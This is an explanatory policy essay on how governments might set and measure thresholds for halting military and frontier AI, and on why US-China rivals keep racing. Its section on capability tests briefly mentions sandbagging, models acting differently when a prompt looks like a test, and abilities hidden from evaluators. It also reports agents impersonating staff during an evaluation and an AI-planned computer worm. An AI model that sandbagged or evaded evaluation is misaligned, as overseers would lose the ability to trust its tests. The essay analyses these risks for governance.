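Russia, China and the United States have all developed glide weapons, so by this test some countries may already have crossed the threshold. A threatened government can still give itself more time to decide by changing its plans. If enough of its submarines would survive an attack, its leader does not have to order a launch within eight minutes, or even on the same day. The government would also need a way to pass on authority if the attack killed the leader, and communications that survived the attack. Direct lines between governments and advance notice of missile tests could help it recognise a false alarm.

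A limit on deployed systems would not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because the officials had time to check the intelligence but did not do so soon enough. Armed forces would also need a rule requiring such checks before they act. For example, someone who had not written the report would have to read the original intelligence before anyone prepared to board a ship.

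## How a threshold could be measured

Minutes of warning are easy to count. Most other limits on military AI have no ready unit, since no instrument shows how close a country is to a decisive advantage, or a model to escaping its operators' control. Governments that wanted to stop short of either would have to pick something they can measure and agree to stop when it reaches a certain level. To be useful, such a threshold has to meet four conditions:

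- *Observable.* Governments can find out whether anyone has reached it, abroad as well as at home.
- *Early.* It comes before the harm, with enough time left to stop.
- *Hard to game.* Nobody can stay below it on paper and still get the capability it was meant to prevent.
- *Unambiguous.* Rivals who look at the same evidence agree on whether someone has crossed it.

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere did well on all four. Each side could detect an explosion from a distance, and a government would normally test a new design before relying on it. Nobody could disguise a 50-megaton explosion as something else, and the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on what a nuclear explosion was. For AI, governments could measure the compute that goes into a model, its results in tests, or its effects in the world.

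### Compute limits

Training a large AI model takes a huge number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). This number is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, and the developer can estimate it before training starts. A limit on the number could therefore prevent developers from creating a dangerous model.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early proposal, would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), for both military and civilian purposes. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have had to show that they followed safety rules. Member states would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits.

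No government adopted the draft, but its main threshold reappears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval and monitoring from 10²². Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took four or five times as much compute as this ban would allow. People could keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

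*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Their compute limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they chose a low figure.

#### Why a fixed cap ages

The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, because developers find better algorithms and prepare better training data. If it falls by a factor of *r* every year, the compute needed after *t* years is:

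C(t) = C(0) / r^t

C(0) is the compute needed today. Suppose a model that can plan attacks on power grids takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and *r* is 10. It will take 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 10²⁴ the year after. At that point a developer can train it without exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Researcher Anson Ho set out the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is ten, with an 80% chance that the value is between 2 and 50. The estimates rest on few data points because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) soon become too easy to show a long trend.

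The value of *r* also depends on what is counted. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds an *r* of about 1.6 from better algorithms alone, with the data and model size held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3 or 4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The table applies the formula to these estimates.

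| Source of the estimate | *r* | Years for a capability to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Where a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to be after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 9.8 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Low end of the three listed estimates | 3 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2.0 | 10²¹ |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.1 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A country trying to evade a cap would use better data and every other shortcut, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant than Gundlach's. With an *r* of 10, the 2023 draft treaty's ban would now have to start at 10²¹ FLOP to prevent the same capabilities. The draft only required safety rules for models of that size.

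Miotti expected the limits to fall, so the draft included yearly reviews. But a cap set at the danger level would be ten times too high by the next review. To stay safe all year, the cap would have to start at a tenth of that level, and negotiators would have to lower it every year against the wishes of companies and armed forces.

A compute cap also cannot be lowered indefinitely, because even small groups of chips could eventually exceed it. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) unmonitored. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, six months to reach 10²³ and 18 days to reach 10²². Once a dangerous model takes so little compute, a government would have to find every small group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail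 before other forms of enforcement.

The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes a cap leaves *r* unchanged. A University of Chicago team writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and to show that they worked. A ban on large training runs might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Even so, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

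#### The cost of using AI

Training compute is easy to confuse with the price of using a finished model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, the lowest cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

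This figure cannot substitute for *r*, although 13 is close to 10. The price of using a model can fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and neither reduces the number of calculations needed to train one. The figure also depends on how prices are measured. Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that AI prices adjusted for quality only about halved each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models do more computing per task.

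The price still matters to an army because it determines how many copies of a model the army can afford to run. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, a budget that paid for 1,000 AI analysts would then pay for 13,000, even with a training cap in place.

#### How well a cap works

Compute limits do best on timing, since they apply before the model is finished. This matters because a finished model is very hard to take back. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

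A number should also be easy for rivals to agree on, but the definition of what it counts can make this harder. Miotti's draft treaty counts only calculations on 32-bit numbers, while developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of that work.

A developer could get around a cap in several ways. It could spread training over many small sites, or let a modest model compute for longer before it answers. It could also train a small model on the output of a large one. According to Ho, an early model made this way kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the compute.

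Compute's greatest weakness as a measure for military AI is that it tracks the resources used to train a model, while yield measured the energy a bomb released. A drone's target recognition or a navy's submarine tracker may need far less compute to train than a chatbot, so a compute cap could miss them. A cap makes more sense for frontier models, whose abilities nobody can fully predict, than for weapons.

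### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do is more direct than measuring compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities rather than compute. AI companies' safety policies already contain capability thresholds. In 2026, the tests most relevant to armed forces concern cyberattacks, weapons design and AI research.

*Cyberattacks.* Researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions built a computer worm that uses an AI model to plan its attacks. The model runs on computers the worm has taken over. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 467* that the worm found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those it found, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in. Overall, about 37% of attempts succeeded. The model fits on a single chip, so even a very strict compute cap might not cover it.

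AI companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. One method is to compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only the internet. This is a sensible way to study terrorism, but a state's weapons laboratory already has experts, so beginners' results are weak evidence of whether a model could help it design a better submarine detector.

*AI research.* A group from Princeton and other institutions gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its attempts. They rejected both. Clark reports that the model handled the engineering well but settled on a narrow approach too early and produced nothing original. The test covered only two papers, so the result is only suggestive, and companies have since released stronger models.

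#### What the tests miss

High scores do not guarantee useful work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. A government that stopped at a certain score might therefore stop too early.

A limit on the index might also stop the wrong model, because the index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A limit of 165 would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable, even though Fable was better at software engineering, the more relevant skill for a cyberattack.

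Tests can also underestimate a model. The Toronto worm relied on software that broke each attack into steps and gave the model the right tools for each. Better tools could raise the worm's success rate without any change to the model. A developer trying to avoid a limit could train a model to do badly on the known questions. Some models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

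Tests also become outdated as models improve. In MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark, models have to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Clark reports that models had perfectly rebuilt 17 of its 25 programs by the time it was released. Once most models get everything right, a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, and governments have to agree on a new test and a new passing mark.

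#### Why secret military systems escape

A company usually tests its model before an armed force connects it to other systems. The military may then add classified data, satellite images, hacking tools and a link to weapons. Anthropic can test Claude, but an outside tester cannot reproduce the information and uses Claude has inside the Maven targeting system. Testing the complete system would mean showing outsiders what it can do and where it fails, which would be useful information for an enemy.

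Barnett adds that a state that bars inspectors from its military data centres may also refuse them access to secret AI research. The refusal is a problem even if the state has no secret programme, because its rivals cannot be sure of that.

METR, an independent evaluator, assessed in November 2026 how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. A government would have much less reason than the public to trust an evaluator chosen by its rival.

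The United States and China plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Common methods would help them interpret a result the same way, but would not give either country access to the other's military systems.

### Effects in the world

Governments could also base the threshold on what the models do rather than what happens inside them. They might agree to stop after a certain number of serious incidents, or when AI measurably shifts the balance of forces. This would avoid arguments about whether a benchmark is relevant to war.

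An incident can become public without the developer's help, because the victim may notice it. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety evaluation. Epoch published a report on the incident, although the agents had not reached any private data. Three months earlier, OpenAI had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* published an article on whether people should have anticipated that incident.

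Near misses like these can be early warnings, but only if the people involved report them. A military has good reasons to hide its own, and the public learned of the false report about the Chinese ship only from anonymous sources. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, September 2026) describes a channel that Washington and Beijing are planning for serious AI incidents. It could help with incidents that cross borders, but each government would still decide what to disclose.

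The main drawback of counting incidents is delay. If governments agreed to stop after ten serious incidents in a year, but incidents tripled annually and the halt took two years to negotiate and carry out, there would be 90 a year by the time it took effect. A single incident could also do so much damage that counting further ones would be pointless.

The balance of forces is even harder to measure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how to measure an American lead in AI as an open research question. During the war with Iran, an American official and the president gave very different figures for the missiles Iran had left. If estimates from within one government differ this much about forces it has just bombed, rival governments will struggle to agree on the effect of software.

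Some changes also give little warning, such as a software update that lets a navy find all of a rival's submarines instead of half. The navy could discover this before a war, in exercises against its own submarines. But it would keep the results secret, so the rival would probably learn of the breakthrough only after deployment.

### How much a positive test would prove

Suppose that 5% of new military AI systems are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, but such a test would be fairly good.

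Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are dangerous. The test flags 40 of these and misses the other 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe systems, so 40 of the 135 flagged systems, or about 30%, are dangerous.

Whether a 30% chance of harm justifies a halt depends on how bad the harm would be. On a simple calculation, a state should halt if the harm would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as giving up the system. A planning tool that might waste some fuel would not meet that test, but a system that might start a nuclear war easily would. In the nuclear case, a state that cared only about expected harm would halt at a probability far below 30%.

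Many governments would probably go ahead anyway. The general who wants the system can correctly point out that about seven in ten flagged systems are safe. The government would certainly lose something by halting, while the harm from going ahead might never happen or might fall mostly on other countries. A halt is more likely if it is temporary and the government loses little by it. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing tests but released a successor within about two months.

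Rivals may also draw different conclusions from the same result. If a government thinks that 1% of such systems are dangerous, the flag raises its estimate of the chance that this one is dangerous to about 7%. If it starts from 20%, the estimate rises to about 67%. Two governments could therefore accept the same test and reason correctly, but disagree about whether the flag is probably a false alarm. They need some agreement on how common dangerous systems are, as well as on how to test for them.

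### Whether any signal comes early enough

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, doubts that governments will get a clear warning. Before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do, and nobody knows how to measure whether it could drive AI research to a dangerous level by itself. A government might discover only afterwards that it had passed the point of no return. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for better evidence.

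A possible reply is that several weak signals together can be more reliable than any one alone. Combining several tests like the invented one shows this, as long as their errors are independent.

| When the government raises an alarm | Dangerous systems caught, out of 50 | Safe systems flagged, out of 950 | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the system | 40 | 95 | 30% |
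| Two tests both flag it | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| At least two of three tests flag it | 45 | 27 | 63% |

Flagging a system only when at least two of three tests agree catches more dangerous systems than a single test and raises far fewer false alarms. But the improvement disappears if the tests share a blind spot. A model that hides its abilities might fool all three, so the signals should come from different kinds of evidence. Clark, in *Import AI 421*, summarises a MIRI list that includes reports from companies, outside evaluations, auditors inside AI laboratories and protection for whistleblowers. A government could combine these with records of chip purchases and incidents.

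The response could depend on how many signals appear. One might lead to further tests, two to a delay in deployment and three to a halt. This makes better use of uncertain evidence than a choice between ignoring a signal and halting all development, although it does not fully answer Barnett. Engineers can work out a smoke detector's error rate from past fires, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show how often these signals would fail.

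The idea has been tried once, informally. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asked how anyone could tell when AI that matches people in every kind of thinking was close enough for a state to build it through a crash programme. Levin and Maas judged that it was not yet that close, partly because leading laboratories did not claim to know how to build it and none had funding of several billion dollars a year. They also expected that a secret state project would cause rumours, and there were no credible ones.

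By late 2026, the evidence on spending had changed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the company would spend in a year about half of the $80 billion that Levin and Maas considered comparable to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Clark reports that 1,337 people, including senior figures at the leading companies, signed a statement saying those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

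Part of this is commercial optimism, and heavy spending does not prove that the goal is near. Still, signals that were reassuring in 2020 are now worrying, and no government has stopped because of them. Levin and Maas had predicted that a state that thought the goal was within reach would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to sprint. A reliable warning could therefore start the race it was meant to prevent, unless governments had already agreed on how to respond, ideally before they knew which of them would be ahead.

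## Why rivals keep going

A government that gets a warning about its own AI still has to consider what its rivals will do. If it stops alone, it may fall behind in a technology it considers vital, and the danger remains because others are still building the system. Two governments can therefore keep racing even when both understand this and wish the race would end.

### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours, who arm in response and frighten it in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the problem and notes that it is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

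AI often fits that description. Suppose a country trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid, so engineers can fix them. The same model could find flaws in a rival's grid. The rival trains a similar model as a precaution, and the first country takes this as proof that it needed its own. Rendall and colleagues add that neither side can count the other's AI the way it counts planes or missiles, so each has to guess how far behind it might be.

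This kind of fear helps explain why rivals start racing. Whether they could stop depends on what each would do if it knew the other had stopped.

### Two games with different remedies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test problems for AI models, describes a limit on autonomous weapons this way. If both countries respect the limit, they stay roughly equal. If one respects it while the other secretly builds drone swarms, the first gets the worst result and the second gets the best. Both therefore cheat and end up in an arms race with a constant risk of accidents.

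In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side would stop if it were sure the other would too. Neither side is tempted any longer to cheat a rival that stops, because the cheat would suffer as well. But stopping alone is still the worst result, so a country that doesn't trust its rival to stop will race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would keep racing to win even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Trust therefore does not solve the problem, and something has to change the incentives, such as penalties for cheating or a less valuable victory. In an assurance game, each country already prefers to stop if its rival does, so the two mainly need a way to convince each other that they will stop.

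#### A worked example

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to a country and losing it to the rival is worth −100. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 1,000 points. If both stop, each gets 0. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

Assume first that the risk of catastrophe is 5% when one country races and 8% when both do. The average results are:

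- Racing alone: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- Stopping alone: 0.95 × (−100) − 0.05 × 1,000 = −145
- Both racing: 0.92 × 0 − 0.08 × 1,000 = −80

The table compares these results with those for a risk of 15% when one country races and 20% when both do.

| What happens | Points for the country at 5% and 8% | Points for the country at 15% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival stops | 45 | −65 |
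| It stops and the rival races | −145 | −235 |
| Both race | −80 | −200 |

At the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whether its rival stops (45 against 0) or races (−80 against −145). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −80 each, although both would get 0 if they stopped.

At the higher risks, a country does better to stop if its rival stops (0 against −65) and to race if its rival races (−200 against −235). This is an assurance game, in which both countries may stop or both may race. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the second outcome the "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. The commentary goes too far in treating this as the only rational result, because in the example a country should stop if it thinks there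 is more than a 35% chance that its rival will stop too.

Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the risk *p* exceeds about 9%, because 1,000*p* is then greater than 100(1 − *p*). This threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it meant losing 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the threshold would be about 1%.

#### Where the experts stand

Informed people disagree about this probability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence. It notes that median forecasts are often around 5% for human extinction but higher for catastrophes in general, including a permanent loss of control. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Researchers are therefore split almost evenly around the probability at which the example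 changes from one game to the other.

These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, so a government could not directly use the answers as estimates of the risk of racing. Two governments could also read the same surveys and reach different conclusions about which game they were playing.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly take the risk seriously. They point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and to the safety institutes that followed. American policy has since moved the other way. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create a new regulator for AI.

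#### Changing the game without agreeing on the risk

Abraham and colleagues find the same two games in a model where countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Hurrying is a prisoner's dilemma when:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* is the value of building AGI first, and *B* is the value of coming second. *x* is the chance that a careful country still comes first against a rival that hurries, and *c* is the expected harm to each country from hurrying. If *A* is 200 points higher than *B* and *x* is 30%, hurrying gains a country 40 points. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 40 and an assurance game if it is above 40.

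Under the formula, the countries could leave the prisoner's dilemma without changing their minds about the danger. Halving the advantage of coming first, perhaps by sharing the benefits, would lower the dividing line from 40 to 20. Competition over bomb size ended partly because a lead in yield was worth so little.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate against cheating. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive only once, which leaves less room for punishment afterwards. In Root's models of the United States and China (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026), repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike both make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the models include growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

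### What the simple example leaves out

#### More than two players

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one won't stop. If each has a 90% chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 59% with five rivals and 35% with ten. Roussel and colleagues also expect a halt to be harder to sustain with more players.

Governments could reduce the number of AI developers by controlling their own companies, but they would have many to control. The United States has three leading AI companies and China has dozens of strong ones, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is about a 40% chance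 that at least one of them goes ahead.

#### Commercial gains

The example also ignores the money that companies and governments make during the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that these gains arrive in every period before AGI, while the catastrophe can happen only when AGI arrives. If racing brings in an extra 10 points a year, then at a 15% risk, racing alone is worth −45 points in a two-year race but 35 points in a ten-year race. Expecting a long race can therefore turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A limit that exempted ordinary commercial products would be easier to accept because companies would lose less.

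Ferguson describes two linked races, one between companies and one between superpowers. The race between superpowers helps protect the one between companies from regulation. Leading the Future, a political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder and a venture capital firm, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority, and it raised more than $125 million in a year. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June.

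A politician facing an election in two years also has a reason to value growth now over a danger that may come later. The country as a whole might prefer to stop while the people who decide would rather continue.

#### Misjudging the rival

In the higher-risk example, each country would stop if it saw at least a 35% chance that its rival would too. If both countries think they have an 80% chance of winning a race, each expects −152 points from mutual racing instead of −200, and that threshold rises to 56%. They cannot both be right about their chances, but the mistake makes both more willing to race.

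Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a halt easier. That may be true of governments that recognize their uncertainty, but a government that is mistakenly confident is more dangerous.

A country may also be wrong about whether its rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and weaker technology controls in AI development than in the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some evidence suggests that China is racing, though. In 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambitions do not prove a national plan, but American officials could easily read them as one. If Washington speeds up in response,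 Beijing may decide that it has to race.

### How far ahead the United States is

China and the United States are much closer in models than in chips. In June 2026, the best Chinese models were 6% behind the best American ones in performance, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. An American expert quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

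The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A nine-month lag could still look small in test scores, and public rankings leave out models that companies have not released.

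The gap in computing power is far larger, mainly because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects about 141,000 by early 2028.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Nvidia's output of computing power would therefore be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

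American chip sales to China could shrink the gap much faster. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed some H200 sales, which would be odd if it believed that the winner takes everything.

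### Does the leader or the follower have more reason to stop?

Roussel and colleagues built a model of a race between a leader and a follower. A country that hurries is more likely to win but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. In the model, the point at which a country would rather stop depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and on the rival's chance of winning if neither side hurried.

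In a race where the winner takes everything and both sides have a fairly good idea of what it takes to win, their formulas reduce to:

- Stop if the rival stops: *C* ≥ 5.18*q* − 1
- Stop even if the rival races: *C* ≥ 19.7*q* − 1

*q* is the rival's chance of winning if neither hurries. *C* is how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, as a multiple of the difference between winning and losing. The table shows how large *C* has to be before each country stops.

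| Country | Stops if the rival stops | Stops even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Follower with a 20% chance of winning | 3.1 | 14.8 |

The leader has more reason to stop, because it will probably win without hurrying, while the follower will probably lose unless it takes risks. In the earlier example, a catastrophe was 900 points worse than losing, and losing was 200 points worse than winning, so *C* was 4.5. At that value, two equal rivals need to trust each other. A clear leader would stop whatever the follower did, and the follower would then stop too. If *C* were only 3, the leader would stop but the follower would keep racing to overtake it.

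The result depends on the model's generous assumption that the leader keeps its full advantage if both sides pause. A real follower might use the pause to copy the leader's methods or buy more chips. With Chinese models only months behind, the United States could lose its lead in models during a year-long pause. It would probably keep its lead in chips for longer, provided it did not sell advanced chips to China.

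On this evidence, the United States has more reason than China to propose a halt, and it could tolerate a short one. China has a reason to accept if it expects to lose the race otherwise, but much less reason if the halt would keep it permanently in second place. If China expects to copy American results anyway, it has little need to race or to sign an agreement.

### The case for pressing on

People may want to continue even if they believe racing is dangerous, because they think stopping is more dangerous while a rival remains free to continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected on these grounds to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, saying that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

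One argument for continuing is that strong AI deters attack, because it makes a country harder to threaten and gives its rivals less reason to think an attack would succeed. Mazarr favours mutual restraint but still wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. A government that feared falling that far behind might act desperately. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that faster progress towards AGI could make the rivalry more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster.

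Distrust is also a good reason to keep going. A government can announce a halt and continue in secret, and a rival that believed the promise might learn the truth only after it had lost. In the higher-risk example, the country that stops alone does 35 points worse than if it had raced. Abraham and colleagues find that even when both countries would prefer to be careful, each will hurry if it expects the other to. They conclude that a halt needs a way for each side to check on the other.

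AI also has defensive value. Attackers will use new models to look for software flaws in hospitals and power grids, whether or not a particular government stops developing them. A country that kept only its old models would defend itself with worse tools. This argument is strongest for AI that finds and repairs software flaws and weakest for superintelligence, which that work does not require.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that racing could improve safety. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. But the lead in models is now only months, which leaves little time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the present American government would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

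### What would the winner do next?

Deterrence, distrust and defence give a country much more reason to keep up with its rivals than to try to win outright. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning it. If the United States built AGI a year before China, China would know that it was possible, start a crash programme, and be able to copy or steal much of what it needed.

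The essay considers what the United States could do with a one-year lead over China in AGI. It could sabotage Chinese projects, or bomb them with the United Nations' approval, but either might start a war. It could share the technology, but that would give up the lead. Or it could enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up. The essay argues that the United States can't rely on asking the AGI for a better idea if the government would refuse to do anything that would work.

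The United States faced a similar question in the 1940s. It began the Manhattan Project to get the bomb before Hitler, and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious project. The American monopoly lasted four years. During that time the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but no president was willing to order one.

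The comparison has limits because a lead in self-improving AI could grow in a way that a lead in bombs did not. But AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either side will gain a lead large enough for global dominance. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon to put AI to use rather than a sprint to invent AGI. If that is right, a country that gets AGI a few months after its rival loses fairly little.

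The answer also affects which game the countries are playing. Suppose a government has no plan for using a victory and mainly wants to avoid defeat, so that winning is worth 20 points instead of 100. Even at the lower risks of 5% and 8%, racing alone then gives it −31 points, which is worse than the 0 it would get if both stopped. If the rival races, the government still does better by racing too. The lower value of winning has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, with no change in anyone's estimate of the danger. Governments that say they are racing only in self-defence should therefore be willing to stop if they can be sure the other side has stopped.

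### Keeping the option to stop

Governments do not yet know which of these games they are in, and they may not find out until late in the race. In their 2026 paper for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States respond to this uncertainty by trying to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however quickly it comes, and by leaving its leaders as many long-term options as possible. They do not propose trying to win the race or slow it down.

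A second RAND paper from 2026 applies a similar idea to relations with China. It argues that keeping future cooperation possible serves American interests, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). A government could follow this advice by funding research into ways to verify a halt before it wants one, and making sure its armed forces could still operate if it had to withdraw a model. It could also avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as reorganising its nuclear warning system around a single AI supplier.

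This is sensible preparation, and it costs little compared with the race itself. But it leaves open when a government should stop, and some opportunities to stop do not last. China may find an offer to halt attractive while it is behind, but not once it has caught up. If a government prepares to stop but never says what would make it stop, its rival also has little reason to expect a halt, and in an assurance game a rival that does not expect a halt will race.

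## Limits set by AI companies

If governments do not say where they would stop, the companies that build frontier models may have to choose a limit themselves. These companies decide what to train, when to release it and what customers may do with it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, faced all three decisions in 2026. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes and held back a model that was unusually good at hacking. In November it announced that its research had reached a danger threshold set in its own safety policy.

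### Refusing a use

Anthropic was an eager military supplier before its dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. Military and intelligence agencies used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations. But the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

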